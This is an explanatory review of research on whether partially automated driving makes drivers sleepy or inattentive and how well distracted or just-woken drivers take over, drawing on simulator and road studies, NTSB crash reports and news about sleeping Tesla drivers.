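Automation had no measurable effect on fatigue during ordinary commutes in Utah. Cooper and colleagues filmed 30 commuters, who each drove a Level 2 car to work for six to eight weeks and had to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day a week. Coders checked 297 hours of video for yawns, heavy eyelids and nodding heads. Painter's tape covered the automation indicator so that knowing the driving mode couldn't influence the coders.

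Drivers showed no more fatigue when using automation than on days when they weren't allowed to use it, but they showed more than when they chose to drive manually on days when it was allowed. This is probably because they tended to take over in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, which keep a driver alert, and to switch the automation on when the road was quiet. Without the days when automation was forbidden, the researchers might have concluded that automation was making people tired.

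This is good evidence about daytime commuting but weak evidence about long or late journeys, because the cameras recorded only in daylight and commutes as short as 20 minutes each way qualified. Watching for yawns and drooping eyelids also misses drivers who feel sleepy without showing it, and a null result of this kind doesn't rule out a small effect.

In *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021) found no sign that semi-automated driving made professional truck drivers sleepier, though they had expected it to. In 2018, ten drivers made both platoon trips and ordinary trips in a single truck on the A9 between Munich and Nuremberg. In a platoon, two trucks travel close together and communicate electronically. The driver of the first truck drives normally. The second truck steers and controls its speed at Level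 2 while its driver monitors it.

The drivers rated their sleepiness on the KSS before and after each trip of about two hours. Sleepiness rose during the trips, but neither its overall level (p = 0.28) nor its rise (p = 0.82) differed significantly between normal driving, leading and following. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if driving mode had no effect. The highest rating in this before-and-after analysis, 5.5, followed a normal trip. Some drivers reported a low point in their alertness during the trip, and their ratings for it averaged 5.8 in normal driving and 4.1 in the following truck. Before the tests, the typical driver rated the chance of falling asleep in the following truck as "medium", but rated it much lower afterwards.

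With only ten drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. When ten people are each compared with themselves, the chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation is roughly 30%. The conditions also helped the drivers stay alert. A researcher accompanied one of the two drivers, and traffic and technical faults kept interrupting the platoon. Only 82 km of each 145 km trip were planned in platoon mode, which is about an hour of driving at the German speed limit for heavy trucks. One driver said he had deliberately kept concentrating because the system wasn't mature yet. Another expected things to be different over a working day with eight or nine hours of driving.

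### Dull and engaging second tasks

An activity other than driving can keep a driver in an automated car awake, but it has to be engaging. *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, by Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, reports a 2017 simulator experiment at BMW in which 56 employees each made two Level 3 drives, with 25 minutes of automated driving before a takeover request in each. During one drive, they answered quiz questions on a tablet in the centre console. During the other, the tablet showed the letters P, q, p and d one at a time, for 10 to 15 seconds each, and they touched the screen whenever a lower-case p appeared.

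The letter task made people sleepy, much as Mackworth's clock task had reduced his volunteers' attention. Their KSS ratings and PERCLOS both rose as the drive went on. During the quiz, the ratings did not change significantly and PERCLOS stayed lower. Jarosch and colleagues report the difference between the tasks as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.71 for the ratings and 0.67 for PERCLOS, both large effects. During the letter task, people first blinked more often and then kept their eyes closed longer at each blink.

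Because the same people did both tasks, differences between individuals can't explain the result. The experiment shows that a quiz is better than a dull task, but it didn't compare the quiz with driving manually or with sitting in the automated car without a task. Most of the participants were young men who worked for a carmaker. After 25 minutes, the tired drivers took over as quickly as the others, though a difference might have appeared in a longer drive.

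The benefit is of limited use at Level 2, because a quiz on a tablet takes the driver's eyes off the road. Music or conversation lets the driver keep watching the road. In the Utah study, listening to the radio was the only secondary activity that increased with automation.

### Why the results disagree

The table lists the conditions that could explain the differences. It omits the study by Jarosch and colleagues because they compared two tasks rather than two ways of driving.

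| Study | Setting and level | Sleep beforehand | Time per drive | Sleepier with automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlström and colleagues | Motorway, Level 2 | At least 7 hours requested; no sleep before the night drives | About two hours | Slightly, mainly at night |
| Flynn-Evans and colleagues | Simulator, monitoring required | About 6 hours a night | 48 minutes | Yes, moderately |
| Vogelpohl and colleagues | Simulator, Level 3 with no other task | Almost 8 hours, or under 5 | Up to an hour | Yes, strongly |
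| Goncalves and colleagues | Simulator, monitoring required | No recent bad nights | Until drowsy, about 13 minutes | No manual comparison |
| Cooper and colleagues | Commutes, Level 2 | Participants' usual sleep | At least 20 minutes | No difference found |
| Castritius and colleagues | Motorway, Level 2 truck | At least 6 hours | About two hours | No difference found |

Longer drives can't explain the larger effects. The Swedish drives were among the longest but showed little or no effect of automation by day, whereas rested people in the German simulator were moderately tired after 35 minutes. Length may still matter, because none of these experiments lasted as long as a truck driver's shift or a full day's holiday journey.

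Differences in sleep may explain part of the gap between the Swedish and NASA results. Participants in Sweden had been told to sleep at least seven hours, while the Americans usually slept about six and may have arrived with sleepiness that a dull task could bring out. But automation affected the rested German drivers even more strongly, although they had slept almost eight hours, so their result must have another cause.

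The difference may be partly because the German drivers had neither a reason to watch the road nor anything else to do, while the Level 2 drivers in Sweden still had to supervise the car. In an earlier truck simulator study that Castritius and colleagues cite, drivers were sleepier than in manual driving when the truck did everything, but not when it was only partly automated. But drivers can also become sleepier below Level 3, as people in the NASA experiments did even though they had to monitor the car.

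Simulators probably also exaggerate the problem, because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash and the scenery is usually duller than on a real road. Christer Ahlström told an interviewer for ANT Neuro's *The eego™ sports project showcase* that tests on public roads are needed to "truly capture the drivers' struggle to stay awake". ANT Neuro makes the equipment that recorded his participants' brain waves, but he knows both methods, because his research institute moved to public roads after years of simulator and test-track work. Road experiments may understate the problem, because a safety driver in the next seat or a visible camera gives people a reason to stay alert that they wouldn't have alone. No experiment described here put the same drivers through the same comparison in both settings, so the size of either bias is unknown.

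Unfamiliarity could also have kept some drivers awake, because a new system may hold a driver's interest for a while. Only 19 of the 89 people in Sweden had used Level 2 before, and the truck drivers were testing a prototype. The Utah study is the best check on this, because its participants were beginners who used the cars for weeks. Their visible fatigue didn't increase over that time, but they fidgeted more and received more warnings from the car, so they may have become less attentive.

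Level 2 automation seems to add little sleepiness over an hour or two for a rested person driving by day on a real road. At night, when drivers are already sleepy, it adds somewhat more. The simulator results are a better guide to what can happen when a driver is short of sleep or has nothing to do. The evidence on night driving is stronger than the daytime null results, because two of the three road studies were small and none followed a driver for a whole day.

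The cars have changed too. The Utah participants drove models from 2017 to 2019, most of which required a hand on the wheel. Flynn-Evans and colleagues suggest that drivers might become sleepy sooner with their hands off the wheel, but didn't test this.

Even a precise measure of sleepiness wouldn't be enough to work out how partial automation affects crashes. Ahlström told ANT Neuro that more passive fatigue would lead to more crashes, but the systems that keep a car in its lane and away from the vehicle ahead may prevent some of them.

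## How often do drivers fall asleep or stop watching on real roads?

There is no reliable figure for how often drivers fall asleep while supervising an automated car on ordinary journeys, and the evidence comes mostly from internet videos. There is much better evidence that these drivers look away from the road more often. Researchers have recorded this with cameras in cars that people use every day, and crash investigators have recovered similar data from wrecked cars.

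### Where drivers look when the car is steering

Naturalistic studies use cameras and sensors to record people on their normal journeys, without instructions on where or how to drive. One of the best known is MIT's study of partially automated cars, which covers 122 participants and 511,000 miles (Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*). Researchers have used its recordings to examine where drivers look when using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, and Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system simpler than FSD.

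*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews numerous studies that found drivers are more likely to do something else when a Level 2 system is on. Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and his colleagues reported in 2021 and 2025 that drivers handled phones and the car's screens more. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were both longer.

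The longest glances away from the road matter most. At 90 km/h, a driver who looked away for five seconds just as a stopped van came into view 150 metres ahead would look up too late to stop.

Some of the difference may come from the roads rather than the automation, since drivers may use the system on roads where they would look away more anyway.

Where drivers look is also a poor guide to how sleepy they are. A driver typing an address into a touchscreen is awake, and a drowsy driver staring ahead may seem attentive if researchers record only gaze direction. The study of Utah commuters did check for visible fatigue but found no increase with automation, even as the drivers got used to the cars and seemed to become less attentive.

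Larger datasets don't necessarily show how often drivers fall asleep or stop watching. Wang and Zhou assembled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, with 20 seconds of data around each one. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, which suggests that many drivers step in on their own initiative. But the published files include video of the road and not the driver, so they can't show whether anyone was drowsy. They also can't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't, because a clip exists only if the automation switched off. If a driver slept for 20 minutes, woke up and later took over, the data would show only the takeover.

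### What drivers were doing before fatal crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 left unusually detailed records. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night. The two crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

The first driver, a 44-year-old man, was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane on a straight, lit stretch of road, where he could have seen it for about 12 seconds. The Ford's camera recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. He looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

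The car warned the driver to watch the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking elsewhere. Yet according to Ford's notes of a conversation two weeks after the crash, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road". Drivers' own accounts are therefore weak evidence of how attentive they were.

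None of his last three looks at the screen exceeded two seconds, the limit that the US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, recommends for the design of in-car devices. The problem was that he looked at the road too briefly in between. People can recognise a hazard in less than half a second if they expect one. But in a laboratory study cited by the NTSB, where hazards appeared in only 1% of road scenes, participants who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Vigilance researchers have found the same difficulty with rare signals, and drivers rarely encounter a stopped car on a quiet motorway at 9.48 p.m.

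The investigators found no evidence that this driver was fatigued. But in the one photograph the camera saved, taken two seconds before impact, his head is on or close to the headrest, his left eye appears closed and his right eye is half open. Someone in the next lane could easily have thought he was asleep. According to the gaze data, he was looking at the screen at that moment, which may be why his eyelids looked lowered.

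However, there is little evidence that he was rested. He declined an interview with the NTSB, and Ford's drowsiness detector could not have helped because it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, happened at 3.16 a.m. The driver, a 23-year-old woman, was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The camera classified her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. Its photograph shows her with her eyes open, holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical model and found that the camera counted looking at the phone as looking at the road.

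She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. The hour and the alcohol would both have made her sleepier, but the NTSB says she failed to respond because she was impaired, was probably using her phone, relied too much on the automation and was speeding.

The NTSB also listed inattention or distraction among the probable causes of every earlier Level 2 crash it investigated, and in each case linked it to overreliance on the automation. One driver, in Mountain View, California, had been playing a game on his phone. In the other cases, investigators reasoned that an attentive driver would have had time to react to such an obvious hazard, so they inferred that the driver had stopped supervising. That inference is reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether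 the driver was asleep, texting or daydreaming.

Investigators who study only serious crashes will nearly always find inattention, because attentive drivers usually brake. We can't tell from these crashes how many inattentive drivers got home safely. The crashes are also limited evidence of how automation affected these drivers, since drunk drivers hit stopped cars without it too. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence of overreliance, because the driver was sober and twice looked away for at least five seconds at motorway speed, which few people would do while steering.

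### The videos of sleeping Tesla drivers

In 2026 the American broadcaster NBC News identified 43 videos of apparently sleeping or inattentive people in the driver's seats of Teslas. Seventeen of the videos dated from that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC also found 13 citations that police had issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and that the taboo has fallen away as the system has improved.

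News outlets disagree about what the videos show. A news-agency report on CNA, a Singaporean news site, is the most cautious, saying that the videos appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* describes all the owners as sleeping with FSD on. Popa describes them as "asleep or otherwise distracted", which would include some who were awake, so the number of sleeping drivers could be well below 43.

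Videos of drivers who seem to be asleep are hard to verify. InsideEVs reports that one woman who looked asleep in her own video told commenters that her eyes were open. Carscoops describes another video of a woman nodding off in a Model X, but says it is unclear whether she was using FSD or Autopilot. CleanTechnica (2026) published a video that appears to show a sleeping driver but declined to say it was real, since someone could have made it with AI. One reader was suspicious because the car's screen seemed to be off.

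*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while the car is moving. Because these owners are filming for an audience, some who appear to be asleep may be pretending.

Still, people do sleep in these cars. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes another case besides the owner who spoke to NBC. A driver whose Tesla hit a patrol car told the authorities that he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode. The owner's remark that the taboo is fading fits the idea that uneventful trips teach drivers to trust the car too much, but one man's explanation can't show how many others think the same way.

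### Why 43 videos don't give a rate

Calculating how often drivers fall asleep requires the number of times they fell asleep and the hours they drove, and the videos provide neither. If all 17 videos from 2026 were genuine and NBC found footage of one in every 1,000 episodes, drivers fell asleep 17,000 times. If it found footage of one in every 100,000, they fell asleep 1.7 million times. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it probably changes from year to year because people film sleeping drivers more once they are in the news. The recent increase in videos could therefore reflect more sleeping, more Teslas or more filming.

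Citations have a similar weakness, since they count only the drivers whom police noticed and decided to cite. A police campaign could raise the number of citations without any change in how people drive.

The number of hours driven is just as uncertain. Tesla's count of paying FSD users doesn't show how long each one uses it, and some of the people in the videos may have been using Autopilot. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require carmakers to report how many miles people drive with automation on. NHTSA never did, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation and recorded NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

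Even the record of crashes is incomplete. American carmakers must report certain serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

Videos also overstate how often drivers fall asleep in automated cars compared with ordinary ones, because a driver can sleep for longer when the car is steering. If one person sleeps for ten minutes in an automated car and another for five seconds in an ordinary one, a passing motorist has 120 times as long to film the first. Someone who sees many videos of sleeping Tesla drivers and none of people asleep in old Toyotas can't conclude that Tesla drivers fall asleep more often.

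Crash records have the opposite bias. A driver who falls asleep in an automated car may wake up before anything goes wrong and never appear in the records, while the same lapse in an ordinary car could cause a crash. Comparing sleep-related crashes would therefore make automated cars look better than comparing how often drivers fall asleep.

### What data would make a fair comparison possible

Researchers would first need to measure sleep the same way whether or not the automation is on. Ford's steering-based detector can't do this, but a camera that tracks the driver's eyes could. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that a congressman's letter to the government quoted a message that Tesla's cars already display, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". So the cars make some estimate of drowsiness, and Tesla may be able to count how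 often they detect it.

Counting a driver-monitoring camera's warnings wouldn't be enough to measure how often drivers fall asleep, because false alarms can outnumber rare events. Suppose drivers fall asleep once every 10,000 hours, and the camera catches every case but also gives a false warning once every 1,000 hours. Ten out of every eleven warnings would be false. People would have to check the recordings, using a fixed definition of sleep such as eyes closed for at least three seconds. Some drivers cover the camera or wear sunglasses to defeat it, and researchers shouldn't assume those drivers were awake.

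The next problem is that people use automation at different times and on different roads. Suppose automation has no effect on sleep at all, but drivers use it more at night:

| | Automated driving | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Times asleep per 10,000 hours by day | 1 | 1 |
| Times asleep per 10,000 hours at night | 20 | 20 |
| Share of hours at night | 40% | 10% |
| Times asleep per 10,000 hours overall | 8.6 | 2.9 |

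These invented numbers show how a simple comparison could make automation look three times as bad when it made no difference. If people used it mainly for daytime commuting, the same comparison would make it look safer than it was. Researchers would have to compare automated and manual driving at the same time of day and on the same type of road. They should also compare each driver with and without automation, because people differ so much in how easily they fall asleep.

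Even that would leave out drivers who switch the automation on because they are already tired. A carmaker could deal with this by switching the feature off in randomly chosen weeks for owners who agree to take part. Researchers would compare all driving in the weeks with and without the feature, including trips on which the owner could have used it but didn't. This would also show whether people take trips they would have thought too tiring without it.

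Such a trial would need to observe about 68 cases of drivers falling asleep to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate, assuming equal hours in each mode and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If people fall asleep once in every 10,000 hours of manual driving, the trial would need about 227,000 hours in each mode. MIT's 511,000 miles come to only about 13,000 hours at an average of 40 mph. But Tesla's 1.74 million paying FSD users would together reach 227,000 hours if each used the system for eight minutes.

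Researchers should also measure how long drivers sleep. Suppose drivers fall asleep equally often in manual and partially automated cars, but for three seconds when they are steering and five minutes when the car is steering. Drivers in the automated cars would then spend 100 times as long asleep, and a failure that gave no warning would be 100 times as likely to happen during that time.

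## How well can a distracted or sleeping driver take over?

A driver who dozes off in a car that steers itself may come to no harm if the road stays clear, but if a stopped van appears ahead, the outcome depends on how quickly and how well the driver can take over. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, mostly in simulators and with people who were awake and heard a warning. They know much less about drivers who have just woken up or who have to notice for themselves that the car is making a mistake.

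### The steps of a takeover

If a chime signals a driver to take control of the car while they are reading a message, they have to notice it, look up, understand the scene, put their hands and feet on the controls, choose between braking and changing lanes, and then act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of 129 experiments, describes much the same sequence.

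Some of these steps overlap. A driver can take hold of the wheel while still working out what is wrong, because the movement is practised and stays the same whatever is happening outside. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get ready to steer barely changed from one traffic situation to another. Choosing a manoeuvre, however, requires information the driver may not have yet, such as how fast the car is closing on the obstacle and whether the next lane is free.

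*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that quick physical responses and considered ones depend on different things. In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, 57 people each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Beeps and a text message warned them seven seconds before the car would reach a crash in its lane. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Until the warning, the drivers did a memory task in which they pressed a button whenever a blue box appeared in the same position as a set number of steps earlier.

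Drivers who felt more alert beforehand and glanced at the road more often were quicker to look up and to press the button that gave them control. These measures of awareness were less good at predicting when drivers first steered or braked deliberately. Spare capacity, which is how capable a driver felt minus how demanding the takeover seemed, predicted this better. Adding spare capacity to a model based on drivers' backgrounds cut its error in predicting takeover time by 12%, compared with 6% for adding awareness. But people rated their capacity after each takeover, so a clumsy takeover may have caused a low rating, rather than low capacity causing the clumsy takeover.

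Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Zhang and colleagues accept braking, steering or pressing a button. In their review, Liang and colleagues count only the driver's first conscious control of the car, which experimenters usually identify as a steering turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal press of more than 10%. A driver who presses a button after one second has taken over by the first definition, but may not yet have seen the obstacle.

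### Why a quick takeover can still end in a crash

How soon a driver must respond depends on how hard they then brake. For example, a car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres a second) might alert the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, when it is 233 metres away. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in 69 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 4.9 seconds of the alert.

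| Braking starts after | Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 8 m/s² | 159 m | Stops 74 m before the obstacle |
| 4 seconds | 8 m/s² | 203 m | Stops 31 m before the obstacle |
| 6 seconds | 8 m/s² | 269 m | Hits it at about 87 km/h |
| 2.7 seconds | 3 m/s² | 275 m | Hits it at about 57 km/h |

The driver who waits six seconds is only about a second too late but hits the obstacle with more than half the car's original energy. The driver in the last row reacts as early as the one in the first but crashes because they brake too gently. A study that measured only takeover time would rank this driver above the one who took four seconds and stopped safely. The example assumes that the car doesn't slow down by itself, though some cars would.

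A slow response can be a careful one. In the Delft experiment, drivers who took longer to steer or brake tended to check their side mirrors more. Those checks take time, but a driver who changes lanes without looking may hit another car. Braking very hard straight away also shortens the takeover time, but it gives drivers behind less time to react.

For these reasons researchers also measure the quality of a takeover, but they haven't agreed on how to do it. In a review, Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, from steering movements to drivers' comfort. Some of them conflict. In one experiment, researchers treated a larger margin before a collision as a sign of quality, but others objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

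### How long drivers take, and what slows them down

Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across the experiments they analysed. This is the mean of 520 averages, one for each group or condition, from 4,556 participants. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the quicker experiments, people only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long they chose to take rather than how long they needed.

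The most useful comparisons are within a single experiment, where researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without another task* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic present* | 0.49 seconds longer |
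| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of only a visual one* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The asterisks mark results that rest on five or fewer studies. It is still plausible that sound or vibration works better than a visual warning, because a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a message on the dashboard.

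Because practice helps, many experiments may overestimate how well drivers take over. Participants often take over several times in an hour and know that another request is coming, whereas a commuter may go months without an urgent one. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. They couldn't analyse drowsiness or the length of the automated drive, because many papers didn't record them.

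Average takeover times also hide the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Most takeover times cluster at the low end, with a long tail of slower ones, and conditions with a longer average tend to have a wider spread. Martens and Zhang (2020) presented the same analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving* and pointed out that collisions are outliers in this distribution. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, half of the drivers took over within 3.5 seconds, but the slowest needed 6.7 seconds. The slowest driver would crash in the braking example above, although the typical one would stop with room to spare.

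Only five of the 129 experiments took place in real cars, where takeover times may differ. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang's analysis. The drivers in such reports are usually trained testers who expect the automation to fail, so an ordinary owner will probably be slower.

### Traffic, conversation and mental load

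Dense traffic seems to slow a takeover more than a conversation does. In a 2016 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, as reported in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers without a second task took 2.58 seconds to take over on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case. Older drivers without a second task showed a similar pattern, taking 2.41 seconds in light traffic and 3.41 in dense traffic. Drivers in traffic have to find a gap as well as see the obstacle, and deciding faster wouldn't necessarily be safer.

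A more recent simulator experiment with 38 drivers, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), also found that the situation on the road mattered more than the second task. A recorded voice asked the drivers to take control either because a pedestrian had walked into the road and stopped, or because a crashed or stopped vehicle was blocking the left lane. Before each request, they held a conversation, did a demanding memory task or had no second task.

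Without a second task, drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds with the vehicle. They also braked harder for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed how long the manoeuvre took, but this doesn't show that the tasks are harmless. Azimi and colleagues started timing at the driver's first movement of the pedals or wheel, so the measure would leave out any earlier delay, such as two extra seconds spent finishing a sentence.

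The drivers also rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding than takeovers without a task, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The task may have kept the drivers alert, or it may have been so hard that the takeover felt easy by comparison. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

A conversation leaves the driver's eyes and hands free. Together with Zhang's results, these experiments suggest that a phone in the hand delays a takeover more than a phone call does, at least when the car gives an audible warning. They are weaker evidence about a supervising driver who must spot the problem without a warning, since a conversation that barely delays the response to a loud beep could still make a driver miss a hazard.

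### How much warning is enough?

Experiments with distracted drivers commonly give them seven seconds to take over. In one of the earliest, by Gold and colleagues in 2013, drivers took over in 2.89 seconds on average when given seven seconds and in 2.10 seconds when given five, but they generally made worse decisions with the shorter time. Even with seven seconds, drivers understood the scene poorly, according to Liang and colleagues' review.

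The review lists 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. These recommendations depend partly on which budgets the researchers tested, because in eight of the 11 they recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommendations leave an average of six seconds after the driver takes over, about twice the takeover time. That average also depends partly on which budgets were tested, but it shows how much of the time budget drivers use to carry out the manoeuvre.

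Tired drivers seem to need more than seven seconds. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* advises that 12 to 15 seconds is enough for most people after more than half an hour of automated driving, or for an already tired person after more than 15 minutes. It adds that, with enough warning, even tired drivers handle the situation about as well as people who have been driving manually. The advice does not cover the slowest drivers or those who are asleep.

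A very early request has drawbacks too. If nothing looks wrong, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The car must also know about the problem early enough. At 120 km/h, giving the driver 15 seconds means making the request half a kilometre before the obstacle. This is possible for roadworks on a map, but much harder for a van that has just broken down.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose that cars should adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. In one experiment they cite, four seconds was the smallest buffer that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. But takeover time is hard to predict. In the 2025 Delft experiment, the most accurate model had a typical error of about 1.1 seconds, even though it used eye-tracking data and the drivers' own ratings of each takeover, which a car wouldn't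 have in advance.

These budgets apply mainly to Level 3, since a Level 2 car may give no advance warning.

### Taking over after sleep

A driver who has just woken up may not be ready to take over. Sleep inertia, the period of impaired performance just after waking, can leave people confused, slow and clumsy. Its effects depend on how long they slept, what stage of sleep they woke from, the time of day and how short of sleep they already were.

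Rested people who nap for 10 to 20 minutes in the afternoon usually wake with little sleep inertia. Studies consistently find sleep inertia after naps of 30 minutes, when deep sleep tends to begin. People who are badly short of sleep can have it after only ten minutes, and they are the drivers most likely to fall asleep by accident.

In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) used brain recordings to confirm that people in a driving simulator were in stable sleep, then woke them to take over. Their takeovers were poor enough to be rated as "driving errors" on a takeover rating scale, and the participants also drove worse afterwards.

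*Resync* (2021), a paper about waking passengers in automated vehicles, summarises two studies by Wörle and colleagues. Drivers reacted about three seconds more slowly after sleep. Sixty seconds should be enough for a takeover, but drivers who had only 15 seconds drove significantly worse. So a warning long enough for most tired drivers may be too short for someone who was asleep.

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 100 metres in three seconds. Adding that three-second delay to the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds gives 5.7 seconds, close to the time taken by the driver in the braking example who hit the obstacle at 87 km/h. The sum is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that a seven-second warning would often be too short for a sleeping driver.

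Another simulator experiment, *Sleep and take-over in automated driving*, found no such impairment. Its participants were rested, and after an afternoon nap of 15 to 20 minutes they drove no worse than people who hadn't slept. In Wörle's studies, participants were supposed to sleep only four hours the night before, and the researchers woke them as soon as they reached stable sleep. Lack of sleep beforehand could explain the difference. If so, Wörle's results are a better guide to drivers who fall asleep by accident.

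*Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) concludes that drivers who have been asleep need more time to take over than the few seconds used in research on distracted drivers. They may first have to adjust the seat, then regain control while still recovering from sleep. The paper proposes allowing one to two minutes for getting back into a driving position. It concerns future Level 4 cars, in which people could legitimately recline and sleep, so the time for moving the seat may not apply to someone who nods off upright.

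A driver who has been asleep can still be recovering long after taking the wheel. In some experiments, a short nap didn't improve people's performance until 35 minutes after they woke. Research on long-haul flights supports planned naps of 40 minutes followed by 20 minutes for recovery, during which another pilot can fly. A driver alone on a motorway has to drive while recovering or find somewhere to stop.

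These experiments all used an alarm or some other signal to wake the driver. The extra three seconds don't apply to a silent failure, because without a signal the driver stays asleep until something else, possibly a crash, wakes them.

### When the car gives no warning

Drivers who are awake also take longer without a warning. In experiments that tested drivers both with and without a takeover request, Zhang and colleagues found that the request shortened the average takeover time by 0.58 seconds. This is a better guide to the effect of a warning than comparing different experiments, where the average was 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without. The experiments without a request were mostly about Level 2, so their participants had to watch the road and less often had another task.

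Even that comparison probably understates the danger of a silent failure, because drivers who never respond, like those in the two fatal Ford crashes, have no takeover time to include in the average.

The best recent evidence from real roads comes from Wang and Zhou's recordings of Level 2 cars. They selected 6,206 takeovers from a larger collection, keeping those in which the driver was staying in the lane or following another vehicle and excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. They measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds.

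In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, but that about a quarter lasted more than five.

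The danger can therefore keep growing after a driver has taken over and begun to brake. The drivers did not necessarily react slowly, because braking takes time to build up and the vehicle ahead may have been slowing too.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 323 cases in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, that vehicle was plainly visible in the video but was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or didn't match. Some of these may have been silent failures that an attentive driver caught, but it's impossible to tell because the recordings don't show which vehicle the carmaker's own system was tracking.

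Watching the road is not always enough to catch such a failure. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested drivers in highly reliable automated cars on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and the car's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. After half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path. The automation didn't respond, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

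The researchers think these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. They had good reason to expect this, since the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour. This problem is different from sleepiness or distraction, and a camera that checks whether the driver's eyes are open and facing forward wouldn't detect it.

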